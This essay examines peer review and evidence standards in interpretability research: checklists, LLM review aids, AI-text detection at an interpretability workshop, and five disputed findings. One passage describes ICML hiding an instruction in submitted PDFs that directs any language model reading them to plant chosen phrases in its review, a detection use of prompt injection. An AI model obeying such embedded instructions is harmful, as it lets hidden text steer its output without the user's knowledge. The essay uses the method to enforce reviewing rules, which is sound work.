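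The two studies can't establish whether checking explains their different results, because the Nature study was not randomised and the interventions differed in several other ways. ARRIVE has many more items. *PLOS ONE* asked for its checklist at submission and, after two requests, let manuscripts through without one. Authors revising a paper for a Nature journal are close to a publication they want, so they have a strong reason to do what an editor asks. Hair and colleagues still lean towards checking as the explanation, citing an earlier randomised trial in which assessing manuscripts against reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final papers.

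Other evidence suggests the same but is not conclusive. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* used software to score papers for mentions of blinding, randomisation and similar items. *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points within a few years of its push for rigor in 2013 and 2014. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published several reports calling for more rigor, but its average barely moved, from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019. Baker, Lidster and colleagues (2014), in *Two Years Later*, note that few animal studies mentioned ethical approval until journals began to require it before publication, after which most did. That requirement was very definite, which presumably helped.

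In the *PLOS ONE* trial, just requesting the checklist lengthened the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine. Comparing each checklist with its paper, at 15 minutes apiece, would have taken about 2,300 hours for the 9,122 submissions to NeurIPS 2021, but under 600 hours for the 2,334 accepted papers. A conference could therefore check late, as Nature's journals did, and make acceptance conditional on the result, although it would have to be willing to withdraw some acceptances.

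#### Checklists in machine learning

Evidence from machine learning itself is mostly observational. In 2019, NeurIPS began requiring a reproducibility checklist, and it also introduced a code submission policy and a challenge to reproduce published papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the programme. Introducing all three together was a sensible way to change a field's habits, but it makes it hard to attribute any later change to the checklist alone.

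The largest study of checklist answers, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson et al., 2023), covers 10,405 submissions to conferences on language processing. Most reviewers called the checklist useful, and the study found signs that reporting may have increased. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Reviewers might have rewarded the practices behind those answers, or the answers themselves. Quite possibly, careful authors also both write better papers and answer "yes" more often. Some authors gave the same answer to every question, which suggests that they weren't reading the questions.

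EMNLP, one of the main conferences in language processing, published the completed checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) extracted the answers from 3,214 of these checklists in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*. Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why, but in the main track 44.9% of the explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. About 6% of checklists contained contradictions, such as a "no" to a general question and a "yes" to one that depended on it.

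Length is a crude test, since ten words or fewer are sometimes enough, as in "We used no human annotators." The contradictions are better evidence, because any reviewer or simple script could have caught them and these papers had all been through review. Jinnath and Zhao also found authors who answered "yes" to discussing the risks of their work but pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters. The deception paper's author could similarly say that she had discussed her limitations and point to a paragraph about the size of her model, without mentioning that she chose the passages by hand.

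Authors knew that these answers would become public, according to Jinnath and Zhao, but this evidently did not make all of them careful. There is no comparison with a year in which the answers stayed private, so publicity may still have made authors more careful than they would have been otherwise.

### Automated help for authors and reviewers

If checklists work because someone checks the answers, and people don't have the 2,300 hours this would take, a language model is an obvious candidate for the job. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this at NeurIPS 2024. Authors chose to submit 234 papers to an assistant that compared each draft with their checklist answers and pointed out problems. Over 70% of those who answered a survey found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise the paper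 or their answers.

These were volunteers, who probably cared more about getting the checklist right than most authors do, and they may not have made the revisions they intended. A revision could also be a change to the checklist alone. An author who learned that her "yes" on limitations was unjustified could switch it to "no", which would make the form more accurate without improving the evidence. The problems authors raised most often were inaccuracy (20 of 52) and excessive strictness (14 of 52). A venue could accept these problems in a tool that only advises authors, but they would be much harder to defend in one that triggered desk rejections.

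*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 submissions. The conference gave reviewers automated feedback to reduce the number of uninformative reviews. About an hour after submitting a review, each reviewer in the feedback group received comments on it from a language model. Only that reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments. The system commented on more than 20,000 reviews.

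Reviewers knew that the feedback came from a language model and could ignore it. Feedback was assigned at random, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the feedback caused it. The studies of the NeurIPS assistant and the Nature checklist don't provide this kind of evidence. But the trial measured the reviews, and better reviews don't necessarily lead to better papers.

Suppose a reviewer of the deception paper writes only that "the evaluation is limited". Feedback might get her to be more specific, and a specific complaint is much easier for an author to act on and for an area chair to enforce. If she has never heard of null baselines, though, she may become specific about something less important, such as the number of passages. General feedback of this kind works on how reviewers express their concerns. To enforce a standard particular to interpretability, the system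 would also have to ask whether the author had run the analysis on a randomised model. That would be easy to add, and a conference could randomise it in the same way, then count how many reviewers asked for the baseline and how many authors supplied it. (People have also used language models to write reviews outright, which is a different matter and not obviously a help.)

### Comparing preprints with published versions

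Another way to measure the effect of peer review is to compare preprints with the versions that journals later publish, but this leaves out preprints that are never published. Finding few changed conclusions therefore doesn't show that peer review hardly matters, or that preprints are nearly as reliable as journal articles. Suppose 40 of 100 preprints have a serious flaw. Reviewers keep 20 of the flawed papers out of journals for good, get the conclusion corrected in another five, and miss the other 15. Journals publish 80 papers, and a comparison of versions finds a changed conclusion in five of them, about 6%, although reviewers dealt with 25 of the 40 flaws.

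Comparing preprints with unrelated journal articles avoids this problem but creates another, because authors who post preprints may differ from those who don't in their field, their resources or their confidence in the result. Some of the difference between the papers may therefore have existed before peer review. Authors also keep working after they submit, so some of the changes between versions would have happened without review.

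The same kind of selection affects data on machine learning. In Huang's simulations with two reviewers per committee, disagreement at ICLR seemed to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year among papers that received a decision. But authors were withdrawing a growing share of papers before a decision, reaching a quarter by 2025. Weaker papers were presumably more likely to be withdrawn, leaving a larger share of close calls. With the withdrawn papers included, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year, which is indistinguishable from no rise.

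The 20 rejected preprints in the example matter most for interpretability, because people can go on citing them. Other high-quality venues later published more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues. Some authors will have fixed the problems before resubmitting, and others will have been luckier with their second set of reviewers.

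## What the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's figures show

The studies discussed so far cover machine learning as a whole or other sciences. Figures on interpretability papers alone come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, where the three programme chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, ran submissions and reviews through a detector of machine-written text. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), they explain that they did this after reading hundreds of abstracts for the 2026 edition. Although they are specialists in the field, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. A reviewer in that position can't check whether the evidence supports the claim.

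### More papers for volunteers to review

The workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, seven months after the previous edition. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from about 13 papers to nearly 200, which accounts for over a quarter of the growth in submissions. The share of papers whose first author was also first author on another submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

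Arditi and colleagues think AI tools probably contributed to this growth, but they don't try to separate that effect from the expansion of the field. Solo papers also scored higher than average on their detector. Whether a person or an AI wrote the text, a solo paper has no co-author who might have asked about a missing null baseline before submission.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop recruited volunteer reviewers for 2026 through an expression-of-interest form. In 2025 its organisers had also asked submitted papers' first authors to review, but did not require it. At three reviews per paper, the 742 papers left after screening in 2026 would need about 2,200 reviews, compared with about 430 for all the 2024 submissions. The number of people who know why a random network makes a useful control has probably not grown as fast.

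### How the chairs screened submissions

Before reviewing began, the chairs ran two automated screens. One flagged abstracts that a detector scored as heavily AI-generated, and the other checked every bibliography for fabricated references. A chair then read each flagged paper and desk-rejected it only if they judged its abstract incomprehensible or its fabricated references egregious. This removed 59 of the 801 submissions (7%).

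NeurIPS (2026) used the same detector more forcefully in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track required people to write their papers substantially themselves. Its chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) based on their detector scores, combined in some cases with what authors had declared about their AI use. The workshop's approach seems fairer to authors who use a language model to write up good work, since a chair had to find a fault that a reader could confirm. It was also more lenient, and Arditi and colleagues say reviewers still often complained about low-effort AI-generated papers.

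Neither of the workshop's screens tests evidence. The deception paper would pass both if its abstract was clear and its references were real.

### What the detector measures

The detector, a commercial product called Pangram, splits a document into chunks and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. The chairs flagged chunks with a probability above 0.75 and scored each paper by the percentage of its chunks that were flagged. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a language model wrote every word. Scores also depend on the size of the chunks. When NeurIPS reduced it from about 300 words to about 100, the share of its position papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

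Pangram scores writing style, so a paper with careful causal tests could score 100% if a language model wrote it up. The deception paper uses twenty hand-picked passages, and it could score zero if a person wrote the text.

Three papers report Pangram's accuracy on different kinds of text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran the same version as the workshop's chairs on 5,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT and on 400 abstracts rewritten by each of 23 language models. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested an earlier version on peer reviews, including some that a model had polished or had expanded from a person's main points. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports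 Pangram's results on abstracts that a model had lightly edited.

| Text | Share that Pangram flagged | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts by people alone | 0.02% | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Reviews by people alone | 0% | Saha and colleagues |
| Reviews by people, polished by a model | 3.1% | Saha and colleagues |
| Abstracts by people, lightly edited by a model | 64–80% | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* |
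| Reviews that a model expanded from a person's main points | 92.6% | Saha and colleagues |
| Abstracts that a model rewrote | 20.2–93.5%, depending on the model | Nakajima and Mizuno |

Pangram almost never flagged text that people had written alone, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise in flagged text since 2024, when almost every workshop review read as human-written. The low rate of false alarms is especially reassuring given that the company's chief executive gave the workshop's chairs free use of the product.

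The results for edited text are much harder to reconcile. NeurIPS had a model proofread and lightly copy-edit passages from ten papers, and Pangram flagged none of them. The test with the 64–80% result used a lower threshold of 0.50, and its model may have changed more of the text. These differences might explain the gap, but that is a guess. Until someone settles the matter, a high score could mean that an author wrote a full draft and asked a model to tidy it up.

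Pangram also misses a lot of AI-generated text. Across all 23 models, Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed from 26.5% of rewritten abstracts in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The model whose text it missed most often, Meta's Muse-Glimmer, came out in August 2026, too late to affect the workshop. But the workshop's totals could still be too low, and some papers counted as human-written probably aren't.

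### AI-generated reviews

By 2026, half of the workshop's reviews had at least one flagged chunk, and 17% had every chunk flagged. These measurements are coarse because each written field of a review is usually one or two chunks long.

Some of the fully flagged reviews may still contain a person's judgement. Suppose a reviewer of the deception paper notes "no null baseline, examples chosen by hand" and has a language model turn this into three paragraphs. Pangram would very likely flag the whole review, even though its criticisms are the right ones. Polishing is less likely to explain the 17%. At the rate Saha and colleagues found, only about 3% of reviews would be fully flagged even if every reviewer had written their own and had a model polish it.

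ICML, which hosted the 2026 workshop, used a much more conclusive method. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the conference hid an instruction in each submitted PDF, telling any language model that read the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. The conference found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use language models at all. It then desk-rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

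ICML's 1% and the workshop's 17% don't measure the same thing. The hidden phrases mostly catch reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste in its answer, and ICML acted only against those who had accepted the ban. A workshop that relies on volunteers also has less to take away from them than ICML does, and a similar penalty could easily leave it with too few reviewers.

#### Higher scores for AI-generated papers

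The chairs also compared the scores in AI-generated and human-written reviews. They counted a paper as heavily AI-generated if at least 75% of its chunks were flagged, and a review as AI-generated only if all of its chunks were. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones.

Arditi and colleagues also compared scores within each paper, in case the AI-generated reviews happened to cover better papers. Across the 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind, the gap grew to 1.38 points, and the AI-generated reviews were also more favourable on all four component ratings.

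With only 24 papers, the size of this gap is quite uncertain. If the difference between the two kinds of review varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure), the standard error would be 2/√24, or about 0.41, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 2.2. The direction is therefore probably right, but 1.38 is not a precise estimate. Detector error is less of a concern for the direction, because AI-generated reviews that Pangram mislabeled as human would most likely make the measured gap too small.

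Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't account for differences between the reviewers, though, because nobody randomly assigned them to use a language model or not. Someone who has a model write a review may be less expert or less interested in finding problems, and might have given a high score without it.

It is tempting to conclude that language models prefer text by language models. Testing this requires scores for human-written papers too:

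preference = (AI reviews − human reviews, for AI-generated papers) − (AI reviews − human reviews, for human-written papers)

The gaps of 0.74 and 1.38 are both estimates of the first bracket. If AI-generated reviews are equally generous to human-written papers, the second bracket is just as large, and there is no preference.

There is good evidence that AI-generated reviews in general give higher scores than human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), three language models gave ICLR 2026 papers average scores of 6.8 to 7.9, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The difference was much smaller among reviews that people submitted to that conference, perhaps because many people who use a model for the text still choose the score themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports averages of 4.43 for the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 for the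 human-written ones.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) suggests how AI reviewers' generosity to papers in general could produce the workshop's result. Fully AI-generated reviews gave higher scores to papers at every level of quality, as judged by a separate human review, and their ratings for soundness, contribution and presentation barely rose with quality. If AI reviewers give every paper much the same score, their scores will exceed human reviewers' scores most for the weakest papers. Heavily AI-generated papers could therefore show a large gap simply because human reviewers rated them poorly.

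AI reviewers may also have a real preference for AI-written papers. In a simulation reported in *LLM-REVal* (2025), they accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. But the workshop's figures fit general leniency at least as well, and leniency also weakens evidence standards, because a reviewer whose soundness rating hardly depends on the paper isn't enforcing them. If one of three reviewers uses a model and therefore scores a weak paper 1.38 points higher, the paper's average rises by 0.46.

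### What acceptance meant

The workshop had room for roughly 200 posters at the conference venue, about a quarter of the number of submissions. In 2026 the organisers added a tier of virtual posters so that they didn't have to reject papers that area chairs considered good enough just because there was no space. This made rejection more informative, since it should now reflect a judgement about the paper. It also removed one source of pressure to be selective, because an area chair can accept a doubtful paper as a virtual poster without leaving out another one.

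Arditi and colleagues don't give an overall acceptance rate. The 200 places can't stand in for one, because they leave out the virtual posters.

In the workshop's figures, rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most text flagged by the detector, and spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as its best, had the least. Over 90% of the spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Heavily AI-generated papers were accepted much less often than human-written ones. AI-generated reviews tended to favour those papers, so human reviewers and area chairs were presumably mainly responsible for keeping them out.

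Part of this pattern follows from the screening. The chairs used Pangram to choose which abstracts to read for possible desk rejection, so many of the papers they desk-rejected were bound to have high scores. The lower acceptance rate of heavily AI-generated papers has several possible explanations. Reviewers may have found flaws in the experiments, disliked the prose, or given up on papers they couldn't follow. Authors who leave the writing to a model may also choose less interesting questions, and a reviewer can reject a paper for that without looking at its evidence.

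These figures don't measure how many unsound papers were accepted. Suppose half of the human-written papers about SAE features lacked a null baseline and reviewers never noticed. The spotlights could still be almost entirely human-written, and acceptance could still fall steeply as the amount of flagged text rose. To find out whether reviewers caught weak evidence, specialists would have to check whether each paper in a sample of accepted and rejected papers had the controls its claims required, without knowing which papers had been accepted. Rerunning some of the experiments would be better, because a paper can report an incorrect null baseline.

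## Case histories of disputed claims and who corrected them

Disputes over particular findings show what happens to a mistaken claim after it appears, which the workshop's figures don't. They show this only for the few claims that researchers cared enough about to argue over in public. The five cases here concern claims from 2022 and 2023. In each, somebody found a specific test or argument that the original work lacked.

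### Two algorithms for one small network

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a group, and combining two of its members multiplication. Researchers can train a small network to take any two rearrangements and output the result. There are only 14,400 possible pairs (120 × 120), and the network learns to get essentially all of them right. It should be one of the easiest networks for interpretability researchers to be sure about.

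Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed to have found the algorithm. They posted the paper in February 2023, and ICML accepted it that year. On their account, the network represents each rearrangement a by a matrix ρ(a), a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. It then scores every possible answer c:

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

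Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it puts everything back where it started, which makes the trace as large as possible.

The method is easier to follow with hours on a clock, where each hour is a twelfth of a turn. The score for answer c to the sum a + b becomes 2cos(2π(a + b − c)/12). For 9 + 5, the answer 2 leaves one full turn and scores 2, while 3 leaves eleven-twelfths of a turn and scores about 1.73.

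Chughtai and colleagues had better evidence than many interpretability papers offer. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The weights at either end of the network looked like tables of those matrices, and the team could extract the product matrices from the layer in between. They also ran a causal test, in which removing the parts necessary for the algorithm destroyed the network's performance and removing the rest did not harm it.

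Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it did something else. In their account, a typical neuron checks one fact about the answer, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3. The second then has to move whatever is in place 3 to place 5. So the neuron gives the first rearrangement a number that depends on where it sends object 1, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the five places. It gives the second a number that depends on which place it moves to place 5, using the same list with the signs reversed. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. Any other total is evidence against every answer that puts object 1 in place 5. There are 25 facts like this, and together they identify a single rearrangement.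 (Rearrangements that share such a fact form a coset, hence the title.)

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six, and over 99% of the neurons fitted the coset pattern at least partly. They then tested the theory by altering the networks. Reversing the signs for one of the two inputs should stop the numbers cancelling, and when they did this, accuracy fell from 99.99% to zero. Reversing both should make no difference, and it made none. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are just 1 and −1, and they argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. ICML published this paper in 2024, a year after it published the claim the paper contradicts.

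Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (October 2024) that both papers had described individual neurons correctly but that neither explained how the neurons combine. The rearrangements are easier to picture with four objects than with five, because four objects can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. Every rearrangement of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the solid, which a matrix can describe, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. The rearrangements that keep a given corner in place form the kind of subset from which Stander and colleagues built their cosets. According to Wu and colleagues, the network works with pairs of corners, which explains why its neurons show both patterns.

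This account also explained why networks in the first paper had learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons (5²) for the set learned more often and 100 (10²) for the other.

They then set a harder test than either earlier team had. A good explanation should let someone guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every question. Wu and colleagues built an idealised network from the explanation and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeded its score for any wrong one. They compared this margin with the largest possible error from using the idealised network in place of the real one. Wherever

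margin of the idealised network > largest possible error

the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of questions for which this holds.

For 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as testing every question. But it guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these didn't match the explanation. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. They also warn against reading too much into a guarantee of 0%, because turning an informal explanation into a calculation involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets.

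Their most useful result for evidence standards came from repeating Stander and colleagues' causal tests on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold. The results went in the same direction. A causal test, even one reported honestly, therefore provides little evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same outcome. A reviewer of the deception paper should ask whether the author ran a causal test and what result would have counted against her explanation.

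Chughtai and Nanda seem to have helped the critics of their work. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]."

Lan and colleagues use this episode as their main argument for auditing, and say the first two papers' methods make them impossible to compare. That seems inconsistent with the papers, which used the same task and architecture. The teams disagreed about which explanation the results supported, and both had already run the kind of ablation a checklist would require.

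### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Ordinary activation patching replaces all of a component's activity, but the information of interest may occupy only one direction in that activity, spread across many units. In March 2023, Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding such directions. It trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. A natural inference is that the model stores the relevant information along that direction.

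Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that this doesn't follow. An early version of their argument was a post on LessWrong, and the full preprint came out in November 2023. They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero in normal runs. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to succeed completely, although it did not change the third unit. It used the difference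 in the first unit between the two runs to change the second unit, which then changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Ann". Earlier research had traced how GPT-2 passes along the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for one block of units in the middle of that route. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside that block and another in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers.

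| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the main channel | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

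Patching the whole block slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name. Removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the rest of the model eliminated most of the patch's effect. The direction in the main channel kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as genuine. They objected to relying on the change in the answer alone.

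Zhengxuan Wu (not the Wilson Wu of the paper on groups), Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, responded in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reproduced the main contrast, with about 70% of answers switching in the main channel and 4% in the block. The two sides agreed on the facts, but Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" because they regard such directions as real features of how networks represent information.

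They also objected to the measure in the middle column of the table. If a model's probability for the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would show a fall of about 50%, although the model would give the same answer. They preferred to count how many answers switched, and by that measure the direction in the block failed. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their choice on the grounds that several components often share a task, and three components that each removed half of the preference would together reliably change the answer. Both points seem right, but the reply does narrow the danger, because a researcher who counted switched answers would have discarded the direction in the block.

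Another of the reply's arguments is weaker. Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and patching along what remains. Wu and colleagues calculated that the third unit of the toy network, which actually determines the output, would fail this test, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they left the remaining vector at 0.45 of the length that the patching formula requires. They say in a footnote that correcting the length would make the result worse, but at the right length the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' example also passes at the right length, because the removal leaves the same direction in both cases, so the test can't distinguish the two in the toy network. This may not hold in GPT-2, where the block's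 output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a further experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues said that anyone using DAS should train on many examples and test on others. In the ICLR version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect appears strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Geiger, who co-authored both the DAS method and Wu and colleagues' reply, is also a co-author of this version.

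Wu and colleagues thanked the three original critics for feedback on their draft and credited them with advancing the field. The critics' term "interpretability illusion" is still in use, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still lists patching along directions among the methods that can produce such illusions.

### Labels for neurons and SAE features

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also warned that a neuron's activity can follow a concept closely without affecting what the model does. They cited an audit of work that OpenAI published on its own website in May 2023. OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responded to, then scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity.

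Jing Huang and colleagues, several of whom later signed the reply about DAS, published the audit in September 2023 as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop. They checked whether a neuron was active on all the text its description covered and on no other text. They also intervened on neurons to see whether the model used them in tasks involving the concept. Even the descriptions made with the most confidence had high error rates. Wu, Geiger and colleagues summarise the second test as showing that neurons strongly correlated with a concept could have little or no effect on the model's predictions.

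OpenAI had itself reported that most of its descriptions scored poorly, so the audit mattered mainly because it cast doubt on the ones that scored well. Outsiders could run the audit because GPT-2 XL is public and OpenAI had released the descriptions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues mention no reply from OpenAI.

The scoring method stayed in use after the audit. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also released in September 2023, used it to argue that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons. In January 2025, Heap and colleagues challenged that kind of evidence by using random networks to test whether a good score required the network to have learned anything. The audit had instead examined whether a description was accurate and whether the neuron mattered.

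In December 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used their result, along with failures of several other methods, to argue for a general statistical test. In the paper's own simple demonstration, the researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random parameters. Several of the main patterns in its activity correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. A random network scrambles words such as "awful" but doesn't erase them, so a probe can still detect them.

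The paper proposes treating random computation as the null hypothesis, the explanation that a finding has to beat. A simple version would run the same analysis on many copies of the model with random parameters and calculate

p = (1 + copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of 19 copies matched the real model, p would be 1/20, or 0.05. Training the SAEs for those copies would take nine and a half days on one processor, at Korznikov and colleagues' figure of about twelve hours per SAE. Many groups could manage that, though it is much more than the single extra run a reviewer might request.

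Authors would also have to allow for the number of features they search. The dead salmon result was misleading because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. If someone tested all 73,728 features of an SAE separately at the 0.05 level, about 3,700 would pass even if none differed from those of a random network. The feature in the deception paper was picked from thousands, so it would need a p much smaller than 0.05 or a test on a new sample of text.

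The researchers report that testing probes against random networks removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They still call this test "a very low bar", because many incompatible explanations may all beat a random network. They trace the idea to work on probing from 2018 and 2019.

### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, posted in October 2022 and presented at ICLR 2023, they tested whether the model still tracked the board. They trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did this well, but linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, did it badly. When the researchers edited the activity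 so that the nonlinear probes read a different board, the model's next move changed to fit that board. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

In March 2023 Neel Nanda reported in a forum post that linear probes worked well after all, provided they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players, so a black piece is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let s be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is about to play and −1 when white is. A piece belongs to the current player when m = s × t is +1. If the model stores m and t, then recovering the colour requires a product:

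s = m × t

A nonlinear probe can calculate the product of m and t, but a linear probe can only calculate a weighted sum of them. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because of what they were trained to predict, and the failure was only weak evidence about how the model stores the board.

Nanda's correction left intact the more important claim, that the model keeps track of the board, and showed that it does so in a simpler form than Li and colleagues had thought. Nanda later wrote up the result with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, and Wattenberg had also co-written the original paper. An ICLR reviewer could have asked for other linear probes, but would have needed Nanda's idea to know which one.

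### Who found the problems

| Claim | Challenge | Months between | What exposed the problem | Response of the original authors | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks multiply matrices to combine rearrangements (Chughtai and colleagues, February 2023, ICML) | Stander and colleagues, December 2023, ICML | 10 | Comparing neurons with cosets, then altering the networks | Discussed the work with their critics | Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found each partly right, 20 months after the claim |
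| DAS finds where a model keeps information (Geiger and colleagues, March 2023, preprint) | Makelov and colleagues, forum post, then preprint in November 2023 | 8 to the preprint, fewer to the post | Removing the part of a direction that cannot affect the output | Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the label, and Geiger joined the critics' ICLR paper | Agreement on the main numbers but not on the word "illusion" |
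| GPT-4 can describe what neurons respond to (OpenAI, May 2023, own website) | Jing Huang and colleagues, September 2023, workshop | 4 | Counting errors in the descriptions and intervening on neurons | None that later critics mention | The scoring method remains in use |
| SAE features are highly interpretable (September 2023, preprint) | Heap and colleagues, January 2025, preprint | 16 | Running the same analysis on random networks | No single reply | High scores alone are weak evidence, but venues don't require the baseline |
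| Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly (Li and colleagues, October 2022, ICLR) | Nanda, March 2023, forum post | 5 | Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" | Wattenberg co-wrote the follow-up | The linear account has replaced the nonlinear one |

Other specialists made all five challenges, and no venue had asked them to. Two of the challenges first appeared on a research forum, as the posters' own new research rather than as reader comments pointing out a mistake. None of the papers credits a conference reviewer with finding the problem, though Wu, Jaburi and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers for suggestions that made the paper clearer. These cases probably understate what reviewers do, because an error that a reviewer catches before publication seldom becomes a public dispute.

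The specialists were also a small group. Nanda helped make the first disputed claim and was a critic in two other cases. Some of DAS's developers had also audited OpenAI's descriptions. In three of the five cases, someone behind the original claim helped the critics or joined them as a co-author. This overlap made the criticism well informed and the replies mostly polite. It also meant that correction depended on a few people's interests, so a doubtful claim that interested none of them could easily have gone unchallenged.

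All five challengers worked on toy networks or on language models with public parameters, so they could examine the models directly, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-4. The teams in the first two cases also released their code.

Better rules would have helped in some of these cases. A requirement to test causal effects would have exposed the weakness of OpenAI's descriptions, and a null baseline would have done the same for SAE scores. A rule requiring authors to compare a direction with the whole component around it might have caught the misleading direction in GPT-2. It is much harder to think of a rule that would have produced the coset explanation or the idea of "mine" and "yours", because the original experiments in those two cases were careful and the correction required a better hypothesis.

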